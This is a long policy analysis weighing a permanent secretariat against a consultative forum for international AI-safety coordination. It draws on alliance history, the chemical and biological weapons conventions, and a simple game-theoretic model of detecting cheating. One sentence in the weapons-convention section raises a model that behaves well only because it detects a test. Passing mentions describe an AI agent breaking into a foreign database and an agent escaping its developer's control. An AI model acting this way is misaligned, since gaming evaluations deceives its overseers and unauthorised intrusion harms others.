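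The Romanian case raises a problem for proposals to create a permanent secretariat for AI. A government that fears the strongest member will suspect that a common staff serves that member, and sometimes it will be right. Agreeing on the staff's powers before hiring anyone is a sensible precaution, but it took the Warsaw Pact three years, from the Moscow meeting to the Budapest one, even with a superpower pushing for agreement.

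### Headquarters that closed and promises that lasted

The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) and the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), two Western-backed alliances of the 1950s, both had a headquarters and an international staff. SEATO's members never really agreed on whom they were defending against. Pakistan worried about India, while the United States had promised to act only against communist aggression. Pakistan left in the early 1970s, and the remaining members closed the organisation in 1977. CENTO broke up in 1979, after a revolution in Iran brought to power a government that did not want to belong to a Western alliance. A larger staff probably could not have solved either problem.

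Rafferty (2000), in *Alliances as Institutions*, takes a more favorable view of SEATO and lists it among the alliances that persisted or evolved over time. She compared it with NATO, the Warsaw Pact and ANZUS, the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States. In her model, the outcome depends on how well members think an alliance performs and whether they have developed some loyalty to it. Satisfied members keep the alliance as it is, or give it new tasks if they are also loyal to it. Dissatisfied members dissolve it unless they are loyal, in which case they cut it down to the parts that still work.

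On this account, institutions mostly delay the end of an alliance. When conditions change, members of an institutionalised alliance first try to save it rather than leaving at once. That seems plausible, but loyalty is difficult to measure separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the only evidence of members' loyalty is that they kept the alliance going, the model explains very little.

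ANZUS allows a neater comparison. Its 1951 treaty created a council of foreign ministers and no secretariat. In the mid-1980s New Zealand refused to admit ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, and the United States would not say which of its ships did. In 1986 the American government suspended its security obligations to New Zealand, but its alliance with Australia continued under the same treaty. Both relationships had the same text, the same council and no staff, so the policy dispute can explain why only one broke down, and the institutional design cannot. A secretariat might have found a compromise, but each government already understood the other's position, and secretariats are better at clearing up misunderstandings than at persuading governments to change their minds.

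The Five Power Defence Arrangements are lighter still. Since 1971 Britain, Australia and New Zealand have promised to consult with Malaysia and Singapore about what to do if anyone attacks or threatens either country. The five have no political secretariat, but they have a small joint air-defence headquarters in Malaysia and hold regular exercises. Their record looks good next to SEATO's, but a promise to consult is easy to keep, and no outside power has attacked Malaysia or Singapore since 1971, so nobody knows how the members would behave under the kind of strain that broke the other alliances.

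### Does joint machinery make allies more reliable?

Leeds and Anac (2005), in *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance*, studied a large dataset of alliances formed between 1815 and 1989, rather than a handful of cases that could be chosen to support almost any conclusion. They measured how formal each alliance was and how much military coordination its members undertook in peacetime, then examined whether the allies proved reliable when a war put the alliance to use.

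Leeds and Anac found no evidence that alliances that were more formal or had more peacetime coordination were more reliable in war. They called the result surprising, and there were good reasons to expect otherwise. Joint planning and common structures cost money in peacetime, and governments supposedly pay because these arrangements make it harder for a partner to cheat and easier for allies to act together.

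Failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, particularly when the test covers only alliances whose obligations were triggered by a war. The study also examines only whether allies keep their commitment to fight, the most demanding one they can make. A staff could considerably improve everyday consultation without changing any member's decision about whether to fight. If the dataset follows the wording of treaties, as its name (Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions) suggests, it may also miss institutions that members built later. NATO's treaty, for example, mentions a council but not the staff or the headquarters.

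Estimates of how often allies keep their promises depend heavily on what counts as a broken promise. Earlier researchers had reported that allies joined each other's wars only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) objects that many treaties apply only in specific circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may not have broken a promise. Similarly, if an agreement to report "serious" AI incidents did not define "serious", nobody could distinguish a government that had broken its word from one that had interpreted the text differently.

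Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a later study of deterrence, co-authored by Leeds, which found that alliances with more peacetime military coordination were better at discouraging attacks. This need not contradict the earlier result. If joint planning deters potential attackers, the well-coordinated alliances that still end up at war are those whose enemies were unusually determined or unusually doubtful that the allies would fight.

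In the 2025 dissertation *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo found nearly the opposite. Among two-member defensive alliances since the Second World War, those with deeper agreements were more likely to see conflict. "Deeper" here combines precise wording with more joint institutions. Leppo suggests that states may build such alliances because they expect conflict, or that a firm agreement may encourage allies to take more risks. For now, the statistics do not support a confident claim in either direction.

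### What NATO's members reused after the Cold War

NATO's survival after 1990 is the best-known argument for standing institutions, because the alliance did more than before even though the Soviet threat had gone. The usual explanation is that maintaining an existing institution is easier than creating a new one. Wallander thinks this is true but incomplete, since the Warsaw Pact was also an existing institution and its members dissolved it.

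Wallander's own explanation uses an idea from economics. Some assets are specific, meaning that they work well for one purpose or relationship and badly for any other. General assets suit many purposes but are less efficient for any given one. American naval bases in the western Pacific are fairly specific, for instance, while an aircraft carrier is more general because it can sail wherever it is needed. Wallander treats an alliance's rules and procedures as assets that can also be specific or general, and divides NATO's into three groups.

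| What the assets were for | Cold War examples | What members did with them after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet threat | Nuclear strategy, large forces stationed in West Germany, high readiness | Cut them heavily |
| Mistrust among the members | Multinational commands, integrated defence policy, civilian control of the armed forces | Extended the practices to former enemies |
| General purposes | The Council and its staff, consultation procedures, SHAPE, compatible equipment | Used them for operations in Bosnia and Kosovo |

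Wallander said her explanation would fail if the members had put their anti-Soviet forces to new uses, or had been unable to use the general assets for new problems. The record mostly fits her explanation. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO reduced its shorter-range nuclear forces there by 80 per cent. The number of command headquarters fell from 65 to 20, but the joint command survived, and NATO could run a peacekeeping force in Bosnia because it had people who had planned and trained together for years. The UN and the main European security organisation also had staffs, but those staffs could not command troops.

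One of the useful but mundane assets is what officials call the silence procedure, in which the secretary general's office sends the members a proposal and goes ahead unless one of them objects. Every government keeps its veto, but over the years governments have become reluctant to be the one that objects, so most proposals pass. An AI body with a consensus rule could use this procedure to work faster, although doing so would give some influence to whoever writes the proposals.

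Working together also forced officers to share information they would have preferred to withhold. In 1994 NATO set up the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint exercises with non-members, most of them former enemies. SHAPE had kept its technical standards secret from these countries for forty years and was reluctant to release them. But exercises do not work if one country's fuel hose doesn't fit another's nozzle, so SHAPE gradually handed the standards over. Something similar might happen if AI institutes from wary countries ran the same test and found that they could not compare results without explaining how each had set it up.

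NATO's discussion forums for non-members did less well. The first, created in 1991, let former Warsaw Pact countries discuss security with the allies, but participants could see that the allies had already settled their policy among themselves. A successor followed in 1997. During the Kosovo conflict, Russia and others took NATO's duty to consult to mean that partners had a part in the decision, but a senior American official told Wallander that only the Council decides. A small group of AI testers that "consults" a wider circle of states could easily face the same dispute.

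Wallander's evidence has weaknesses. Besides NATO documents, she relied on interviews with one analyst and fifteen American officials who had worked on the alliance's adaptation, and such officials are likely to think well of the procedures they used. The officials also agreed that inertia and American determination, more than adaptation, had kept the alliance going in the early 1990s. Wallander doubts that American power explains the general pattern, because the European Union grew stronger in the same years without much American help. That shows that an institution can develop without American backing, but not that NATO would have done so.

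### The selection problem

Alliances with a staff can last longer than those without one even if the staff has no effect, because members whose interests match are more likely to stay allied and also find it easier to agree on a budget and a headquarters. Consider an invented example of 100 alliances. Interests match well in half of them, and 80 per cent of these last, with or without a staff. Interests clash in the other half, and only 40 per cent of these last, again with or without a staff. If 40 of the well-matched alliances and 10 of the others have a staff, then 72 per cent of the alliances with a staff last, against 48 per cent of those without, a difference of 24 percentage points that comes entirely from how well the members' interests match.

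The evidence from alliances has a selection problem. States that already agree are more willing to build strong institutions, so when those institutions survive, that does not show that their staff were the cause.

A shared threat can mislead in the same way, because it can lead governments both to build institutions and to stick together. NATO acquired its staff because of the Korean War, and other alliances probably built institutions in response to threats too. *Executive Decision-making Constraint and Alliance Institutionalization*, Parowczenko's master's thesis on two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001, suggests that a more threatening environment led some pairs of governments to agree to more military institutions.

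Selection can also hide a real benefit, since some governments build institutions because they don't trust each other. When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, it agreed not to have its own general staff, which in effect put its forces under the allied commander. Its neighbours wanted this because they feared German power. Leppo's results suggest that as the weaker partner in an alliance becomes more reliable, the level of joint institutions first falls and then rises, so the least and most trusted partners get more of them than those in between. If distrustful allies build strong institutions and quarrel anyway, a simple count of quarrels will make the institutions look useless even where they prevented something worse.

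Another difficulty is that most studies include only alliances that formed. A book by the political scientist Poast, discussed in an ISSF roundtable, also covers failed negotiations, such as those between Britain and Germany in 1901. Poast finds that joint war planning plays a key part in solidifying alliances. Planning may build trust, or governments with compatible plans may have been likely to become allies anyway.

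NATO after 1990 is probably the strongest evidence that a staff helps hold allies together, because it comes closest to a case in which one thing changed and most others did not. The threat disappeared, but the staff remained and the alliance survived. American leadership remained too, though, so even this case can't settle the question.

### From allies to rivals

The United States and China both face danger from AI, but they have no common enemy and each regards the other as its main competitor, so they lack much of what held these alliances together. Allies exchange secrets to keep them from an adversary, whereas American and Chinese officials would be giving secrets to an adversary. A joint body would also have two dominant members, rather than a single one that could pay most of the costs and pressure the others.

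The way allies dealt with mistrust among themselves is the part of the alliance record most applicable to AI coordination. Wallander argues that managing such mistrust requires different tools from defence against an enemy: reliable information about what others are doing, mediation, and rules that bring difficult states in. NATO's handling of West Germany is the most notable success, but it depended on unusual conditions. West Germany was a defeated country that regained its sovereignty and its right to arm in exchange for accepting controls, and nobody can offer the United States or China a comparable exchange.

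Disputes over other subjects can also threaten cooperation. In 1956 the three ministers told NATO's members, who were already allies, that political cooperation and economic conflict could not be reconciled. American restrictions on chips already affect what China is willing to discuss about AI. The dispute over New Zealand's ports suggests that one such disagreement can undo decades of cooperation, even when both sides want to continue. The Concert of Europe and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included rivals from the start, may be closer parallels than alliances.

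The alliance evidence is more encouraging for governments that already trust one another and whose AI institutes already work together. These governments are willing to consult, and the dangers they test for will keep changing, so general habits of consultation and a staff that can take on new problems should help them more than a system built for one risk. The Five Power Defence Arrangements may be the more realistic model for the United States and China, because two governments that are wary of each other can keep a promise to consult without first agreeing on anything else.

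## The case for a permanent secretariat

A promise to consult is easy to keep, but it may protect nobody. Governments may want more from a rival, such as a commitment to test every frontier model for certain dangers before its release. They then need some way of telling whether the rival is keeping its word. Supporters of a permanent staff start from this problem, and their argument has four premises:

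- Rivals can cooperate only if each can find out whether the others are complying.
- A standing staff finds this out sooner than officials who meet a few times a year.
- Governments believe the staff's findings more readily than they believe a rival's.
- The staff keeps its records and skills when governments change.

The argument draws heavily on *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998), which singles out two properties of formal organisations, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that a single lasting body does a job its members would otherwise do separately, and independence means that the body can act with some freedom from them. The claims about speed and memory depend mostly on centralisation, and the claim about belief depends on independence. A small office that arranges meetings is centralised but has hardly any independence,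 so the full argument doesn't apply to it.

### When states centralise

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat institutions as designed by states to solve particular problems. They describe an institution by its membership, the issues it covers, how much a central body does, who controls decisions and how easily the rules can change. They offer several conjectures about when states will choose each design.

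Four of these concern centralisation. States should centralise more when they are less sure what others are doing, when they are less sure of the facts (such as how dangerous a technology is), when more states are involved, and when each has more to gain by cheating. Most of this fits frontier AI quite well, but the number of states involved depends on the task. Few governments have a frontier developer on their territory, so those few could bargain over testing directly, whereas nearly every government would want to receive warnings.

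Koremenos and colleagues did not derive the conjectures formally, and each holds only if everything else stays the same. A more serious problem is that the conjectures predict what sensible states will build, so they aren't evidence that a staff works. If states create a staff where cheating is tempting, that shows they expected it to help, but they may have been wrong.

A central body can help its members without governing them, although people often assume it must be a kind of world government. The International Monetary Fund, for example, collects and publishes figures on its members' international payments, so that each member doesn't have to gather them on all the others. Koremenos and colleagues regard this sort of work as the least intrusive form of centralisation.

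### Why rivals need to know who is complying

Abbott (1993) writes in *Trust but Verify* that many earlier theorists of cooperation paid little attention to where governments get their information. The article examines the parts of arms control treaties that produce it. Raustiala (2010), who uses a dataset of nearly 200 treaties in *Information and International Agreements*, writes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. In arms control, Chayes (2006) gives verification two functions, reassurance and deterrence. It is meant to assure honest governments that they are not the only ones complying and to make dishonest ones expect to be caught.

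Some agreements need no proof of compliance. If AI institutes agree on a common format for test results, none of them gains by secretly using another, so they only have to learn which format the others prefer. An agreement to delay a profitable release until testers have finished does need proof, because a government whose developer skips the delay gains an advantage over those that wait.

Even then, the information may come from someone other than a secretariat's staff. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that treaty organisations rarely gather it entirely on their own. Most human rights bodies do little more than collect governments' reports on themselves. The WTO enforces its rules only when a member complains, and campaign groups expose many environmental violations. Dai compares this to how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Members of Congress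 cannot watch every agency, so they make it easy for people an agency has harmed to complain. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, as opposed to "police patrol" oversight.

In Dai's theory, the choice of monitoring depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily detect it and whether their own government shares their interests. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign database has a victim who may notice, as Australia's government did in September 2026. A developer that skips a promised test harms nobody until the model does some damage, and even then nobody may connect the damage with the missed test. An employee could report the missed test, at some personal risk. So the need for monitors who look for violations without waiting for a complaint seems greater for testing commitments than for incidents with an obvious victim.

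### How quickly someone has to find the cheating

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose two governments have each promised that their developers' models will be tested before release. Every quarter, each government either keeps the promise or secretly lets its developers break it. A government receives T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply and P if both cheat, where T > R > P. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains for a while by cheating alone, but both are worse off when both cheat than when both comply.

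The discount factor, d, measures patience. At d = 0.9, a government values a benefit next quarter at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. A government that always complies gets R every quarter, which is worth

R / (1 − d).

If it cheats and the other side finds out after L quarters, it gets T for those L quarters. The other side then stops cooperating for good, so it gets P from then on. Cheating is worth

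[T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side shrinks as the lag grows, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. Governments with a quarterly discount factor of 0.9 will then cooperate even if cheating stays hidden for six quarters, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53. With a factor of 0.8, they will cooperate if cheating stays hidden for three quarters (0.8^3 is about 0.51) but not if it stays hidden for a year (0.8^4 is about 0.41).

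Koremenos and colleagues measure how hard an agreement is to enforce by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation still holds. In this example, that discount factor rises quickly as the lag increases.

| Time until someone finds the cheating | Lowest discount factor that supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.50 |
| Two quarters | 0.71 |
| One year | 0.84 |
| Two years | 0.92 |

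A staff that shortened the lag from a year to three months would therefore lead governments with a discount factor between 0.50 and 0.84 to comply instead of cheating. More patient governments would have complied anyway, and less patient ones would still cheat.

Staff who look for cheating all year could deter it better than officials who compare notes on a known date, even if they take just as long on average to find it. Suppose the staff had a 25 per cent chance of discovering the cheating in each quarter. The average lag would still be a year, but cooperation would just hold at a discount factor of 0.8, where a fixed lag of a year fails. A cheating government can count on three more quarters of gains after the first if the lag is fixed, but if it is random, the government might lose all of them, and early losses weigh more than late ones.

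This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes two identical governments, payoffs that never change, punishment that lasts forever and no false alarms. If false alarms did occur, a single mistaken accusation would end cooperation permanently. A staff might also help here. Koremenos and colleagues note that a central body can interpret behaviour as well as report it, so that members can tell a deliberate breach from an excusable one.

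The payoffs may also understate the temptation to cheat on AI. If a government thought that a few months' lead would be decisive, it might put T at 20 instead of 5. The threshold would rise to about 0.89, and even governments with a discount factor of 0.9 would cooperate only if they could expose cheating within one quarter. An international office seems unlikely to do that reliably.

The model also overstates the benefit of a staff by comparing it with officials who learn nothing between meetings. Large states have intelligence services that work all year. The United States may learn about a Chinese developer's skipped test sooner from its own spies than from any international office, and China may learn about an American developer's skipped test the same way. A staff would shorten the lag mostly for governments that have no such services, or whose services can't show their evidence to anyone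 else.

### Two weapons conventions

A secretariat's staff can learn quickly only if members let them inspect. Two treaties against weapons of mass destruction show how much this matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives its staff no right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and gave its staff that right.

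| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | None of its own until 2006, then a support unit of three or four people in Geneva | Roughly 500 people at the OPCW |
| Routine work | Collects members' annual declarations and helps prepare meetings | Checks declarations and inspects declared military and industrial sites |
| What happens when a member suspects a violation | Members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council; the unit cannot investigate | A member can demand an inspection of another's territory; the staff can investigate alleged use |

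The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly continued a huge weapons programme. Kerr's *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* describes how officials disguised work on smallpox, plague and anthrax as civilian medical research and invented explanations for outbreaks caused by accidents. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Thirteen years later, a Russian president admitted that the military was responsible.

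Inspectors alone may not have been enough to fix the convention. Kerr also notes that Soviet officials arranged staged tours for international inspectors. A staff that sees only what its hosts choose to show may be worse than none, since its visits can make a false story more credible. The equivalent for AI would be testers who receive a specially prepared version of a model, or one that behaves well only because it detects a test.

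The support unit's limits became clear in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Members held a formal consultation but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to order an investigation, but only Russia and China voted for it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The unit's staff could help organise the consultation, but they had no authority to enter a laboratory and report what was there. Inspectors with that authority might have helped the accused governments as much as the accuser.

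Governments had tried to create that authority, but their talks on declarations and visits collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. AI developers would probably raise the same objections to inspections of their own offices.

The chemical inspectors have done much better. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. They had more difficulty with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but chemical attacks there continued. After an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, an OPCW team took about three months to establish that people had been exposed to sarin, a nerve agent.

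The team had no authority to say who was responsible. A separate body, run jointly with the UN, blamed the Syrian government that October, and Russia blocked the renewal of that body's mandate the next month. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. The staff's first report doing so appeared in April 2020, on attacks in March 2017. So the staff could establish what had happened within months, but naming the attacker took three years, partly because members were still arguing over whether the staff were allowed to do it.

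Members have also been reluctant to use the powers they granted. No member demanded a surprise inspection of another in the convention's first 25 years. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might have to receive inspectors in return.

The contrast between the conventions does not prove that staff made the difference. Chemical weapons usually require large quantities of material and recognisable factories, while a dangerous biological programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory. States may have accepted chemical inspectors because inspection was easier and revealed less, the same selection problem that affects the evidence on alliances. AI resembles both. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is difficult to hide, but an inspector cannot tell from outside what the computers are doing, and somebody could copy the finished model onto a portable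 drive.

The comparison is also a stronger argument for inspectors than for secretariats. The three or four people in Geneva are a permanent staff too. They can remind governments to send their declarations, but they do almost nothing to help detect violations sooner. Governments that dislike intrusion would most likely offer an AI body a similar staff.

Inspection rights are useful whatever the inspectors find. Koremenos and colleagues observe that a government's willingness to accept central inspection itself reveals something about its aims. Refusal is harder to interpret, since an innocent government may want to protect its companies' secrets from a competitor.

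### Whose findings governments believe

Few people in Beijing would believe an American report that China had broken an AI agreement, and few in Washington would believe a Chinese report about an American company. A staff that answers to both governments could in principle be more credible. Koremenos and colleagues describe a trade dispute in which European governments restricted imports of American beef from cattle treated with hormones, and outsiders could not tell whether the governments were protecting consumers or farmers. A panel appointed by the WTO ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. Neither side's own experts could have settled the scientific question.

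The Europeans kept their restrictions anyway and put up with American retaliation. According to Koremenos and colleagues, states more often obey WTO rulings, even though the organisation cannot enforce them, because open defiance damages their reputation.

A secretariat has more trouble getting its findings believed in matters of war. Another part of Inkstick's series *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, to which Kerr contributed, argues that bodies like the OPCW are effective only if governments accept their procedures and findings as legitimate, and that Russia's conduct over Syria had already weakened this acceptance. Russia never accepted that its Syrian ally was guilty, but enough other members did to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. A secretariat's findings probably matter most to governments that have not yet taken a side, and many governments would be in that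 position in a quarrel between the United States and China.

A secretariat's independence is difficult to maintain when members control the budget and the senior posts. In 2000 the members of the OPCW reappointed its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, without opposition. Two years later the American government campaigned to remove him, and members voted to do so by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. American officials accused him of bad management. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering war. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

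Whatever the true reason, later heads of the OPCW knew the same could happen to them. The OPCW's findings on Syria supported American accusations, and the episode gave governments that disliked those findings a reason to question the organization's independence.

Stone (2013) argues in *Informal governance in international organizations* that powerful states influence organisations by lobbying their executives and shaping their agendas, as well as by voting. In his account, weaker members tolerate this when the powerful state's interests are strongly at stake, and in return get more formal say in ordinary times than their size would justify. If they refused, the powerful state might leave, and the remaining members would benefit less from cooperation. The manipulation must still carry some penalty, usually bad publicity, or it would become routine.

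Stone argues that such influence is easiest to exert when executives have wide discretion and hardest when decision-makers must justify their decisions with legal reasoning, as judges do. This suggests that an AI secretariat should have written definitions of a breach in advance and be required to publish reasons for each finding, as far as secrecy allows. A single director with broad discretion would act faster, but would also be the obvious target for pressure from a large member.

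An AI body that included both the United States and China would not quite match Stone's usual case of a leading state and its followers. He expects close cooperation to require more transparent and formal rules when more countries gain the power to manipulate the agenda. Two rival powers might keep each other from abusing their influence, but they might also fight over every senior appointment until nobody with a strong reputation wants the job.

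### Staff with aims of their own

Members employ a staff because it will know things they don't, but that same knowledge gap makes it hard for them to check whether the staff is doing what they asked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Koremenos and colleagues report that governments mainly fear that central bodies will waste money and gradually expand their authority.

The staff of an AI secretariat could be biased toward overstating or understating dangers. They might exaggerate because alarming results strengthen the case for a larger budget. But testers also depend on developers and host governments for access, and they may soften findings to keep it. This second risk gets less attention but may be more likely if access stays voluntary.

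Members can limit both with short mandates, outside audits and votes on every new task, but each of these also gives a member another chance to block an unwelcome investigation. A staff that posed no risk to members would have little independence, which would make its findings less believable.

One way to ease the conflict is to give the staff work that requires little judgement. In the coffee trade, importing countries reported the shipments they received from exporting countries, and the International Coffee Organization compiled the reports. This made it possible to catch exporters who broke the rules without inspections. An AI office could similarly compare the models on sale in each member country with the models that developers' governments say they have tested. It would miss models that companies use only internally, but nobody would have to rely on the office's judgement.

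Governments can also keep enforcement at the national level. The 1998 convention against bribing foreign officials relies on national laws and courts, and its central inspection system checks only that states police their own companies. Koremenos and colleagues use the convention to show that a modest central body can be effective without coercive power. For AI, the equivalent would be inspecting national institutes' testing procedures, which is less intrusive than inspecting the models.

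### Memory, and organisations that outlive their use

Dai draws on a model of medieval trade fairs, as do Koremenos and colleagues. A trader knew whether his own partner had cheated him, but other traders had no way to find out. An official called the law merchant recorded complaints and judgements, so anyone could check a partner's record before making a deal. A trader who cheated one partner then damaged his prospects with all the others.

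A secretariat could keep the same kind of record about governments. Officials who negotiated an AI agreement may be gone after the next election, and their successors may sincerely disagree about what it meant. Secretariat staff who attended the negotiations and have the files can prevent many of these disputes. Dai cautions that international agreements are more complicated than trade fairs, because the effects of a violation can take a long time to appear and a government may not care about the people it harms.

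A permanent secretariat is more likely to retain its files than its staff's skills. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years of service, which lets more nationalities take a turn and prevents a permanent bureaucracy from forming, but also forces out experienced inspectors. Expertise goes out of date much faster in AI than in chemistry. A tester who spent 2023 learning to examine chatbots would have needed considerable retraining to examine agents, so a secretariat that gave its staff permanent contracts could end up preserving outdated skills.

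A secretariat can also outlive its usefulness, because its staff want to keep their jobs and no government gains much from being the one to close it. It may keep holding meetings and publishing reports that no government acts on. A secretariat that can attract good people and has some freedom to take on new work is probably less likely to decline this way, which would be a reason to make it capable and fairly independent from the start. But causation could also run the other way, because talented people avoid organisations that are already failing.

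According to Vabulas and Snidal, about a third of the formal organisations that states created between 1815 and 2015 have closed. A permanent secretariat is therefore less certain to last than its name implies. When the League of Nations closed in 1946, its archives passed to the United Nations. A government that gives secrets to an AI body should ask who would inherit the files if the body closed.

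Governments could plan for the secretariat's decline by setting it up for a fixed term. Koremenos and colleagues mention commodity agreements that typically lapse after five to seven years unless members negotiate a renewal. Five years is a long time in AI, but a shorter term would give every large member frequent chances to threaten to let the body lapse. It would also make hiring harder, because good testers would be giving up far higher pay at a developer for a post that might soon disappear.

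## The case for a consultative forum

The argument for a consultative forum is that rival governments will join one sooner because it takes no authority from them, and will speak more freely there because they control their own information. They can also change its agenda as fast as AI changes, and let it lapse without a crisis if it stops being useful. A forum without staff also avoids many of the problems of a secretariat, such as hiring testers and protecting their independence.

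Most of the reasoning comes from Vabulas and Snidal, who assume that governments prefer the weakest institution that will do a job, because stronger ones take away more of their independence and take longer to negotiate. They accept that this limits what a forum can do. Its members can pool information, write reports together and agree on common standards, but nobody in it is independent enough to monitor them, so governments that mainly fear cheating will need a more formal institution. A forum can still do more than host discussions, since Abbott and Biersteker (2024) show in *Soft Pooling* that governments can make decisions together without creating legal obligations or authorising a body to act for them.

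### Joining sooner and speaking freely

China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan began holding annual summits in 1996, although some of them still disputed their borders. According to Vabulas and Snidal, these differences made deeper commitments unattractive, yet the group, known as the Shanghai Five, settled border disputes and agreed on measures to reduce military mistrust. Although the group was informal, the presidents put some of their promises about troops near the border into treaties. In 2001 they founded a formal organisation, which now has a secretariat in Beijing.

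Starting early is worth most when the near future matters most. Suppose a forum would bring a benefit of F every year from now on. A secretariat would bring S every year, but only after n years of negotiation, which succeed with probability p. Over a period of T years, the secretariat is the better choice only if

S / F > T / [p × (T − n)].

If the negotiations take three years, as the Warsaw Pact's talks on its joint command did, and have an even chance of success, the secretariat would have to be five times as useful per year to match the forum over five years. Over 20 years, it would have to be only about 2.4 times as useful. These numbers are invented. Governments also don't have to choose, because they can meet in a forum while they negotiate, but the forum may then become an excuse not to create a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal note that some governments use informal organisations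 to block the creation of formal ones.

The second premise is that informal groups can keep their discussions secret. Their members usually don't have to record votes or keep other written records, and they avoid the disclosure rules that have become standard in formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal describe a conference call that G20 governments held in August 2011 to discuss falling financial markets. The governments published no agenda or minutes, and the public learned of the call from the South Korean government. On a similar call, an official could admit that a domestic company had lost control of an AI agent, and the admission would not create a document that a court might later demand.

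This argument seems more persuasive for friendly governments than for rivals. An American official would assume that a Chinese counterpart was taking notes, even if the forum's rules forbade it. The lack of a record also makes it harder to settle later disagreements between governments about who received a warning and what was in it.

### Changing the subject and stopping

Germany, France and Poland created the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help their countries reconcile. Ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Relations cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Germany's chancellor tried to revive the group to discuss energy, Russia and refugees. None of these changes of purpose required the countries to amend a charter or find new work for staff. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that this adaptability explains why informal organisations survive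 so long even though they have no employees with an interest in defending them.

An existing forum can also grow quickly in a crisis. Finance ministers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, presidents and prime ministers adopted the format and held their first summit two months later.

Leaving a forum is just as easy. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members of the G8 cancelled that year's summit in Sochi and met without Russia in Brussels. They needed no legal procedure to do this, but they lost a regular meeting with a rival just as relations became dangerous. If an AI forum is this easy to abandon, its members may do so because of a crisis, when they would most need to talk.

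Vabulas and Snidal, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lipson, add that when governments skip ratification, they also skip the public debate that could win an agreement support at home and hold them to account. A new president may give little weight to a promise about AI that a predecessor made at a summit.

### Roger's objection

Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments often choose informality for reasons that have little to do with the problem they face, whereas the discussion above presents it as a sensible response to that problem.

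In his account, the choice depends first on who negotiates. Elected politicians tend to like treaties, which bring prestige and are hard for their successors to undo. Independent regulators prefer informal arrangements, because a treaty would bring legislators and diplomats into their work. Politicians choose informal arrangements when opponents at home could block a treaty. In the 1940s, for example, American policymakers built up the GATT because Congress was unlikely to accept the trade organisation they had planned. If governments disagree about the form, the one with the most bargaining power usually gets its way, as when European governments that wanted something more formal than the GATT had to go along with the United States.

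Roger tested this on 90 organisations that 25 mostly rich democracies created between 1950 and 2005. He measured the negotiators' independence by using lists of them to see how many came from independent agencies, and he measured domestic obstacles with an existing index of how many people or institutions at home could block a policy. He gave richer countries more weight. A one-standard-deviation increase in the negotiators' independence raised the probability of an informal organisation by about 20 percentage points, and the same increase in domestic obstacles raised it by about 13.

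The rival explanation fit the data less well. Greater scope for cheating lowered the probability of informality by about 15 percentage points, as Vabulas and Snidal would expect. But a greater need for confidentiality also lowered it, by about nine points, contrary to their prediction. Urgency, uncertainty and differences between the members' interests had no clear effect.

Roger's measure is too crude to test the secrecy argument fairly. He counted any organisation that dealt with security or money as needing confidentiality, even if most of its work was public. The sample is small and excludes organisations that included China or the Soviet Union, so it provides little evidence about rivals. Some of his informal organisations also have their own staff, as in his later counts with Rowan. The pattern may not apply to AI institutes either, since the American and British ones belong to government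 departments and are not independent regulators.

His main point still holds, though. The popularity of informal forums is weak evidence that they work. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so American negotiators have a reason to prefer informal arrangements on almost any subject. On AI, the United States can also accept having no international body, which gives it a stronger bargaining position than governments that want one. An informal AI forum might therefore reflect what the United States could accept more than what testing requires. What rivals have done in forums is better evidence of whether forums work among rivals.

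### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, the four main powers that defeated Napoleon, agreed in 1815 to keep meeting to discuss the peace, and they admitted France in 1818. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no headquarters or common staff, and after the first few years the powers met only when they had a problem to discuss.

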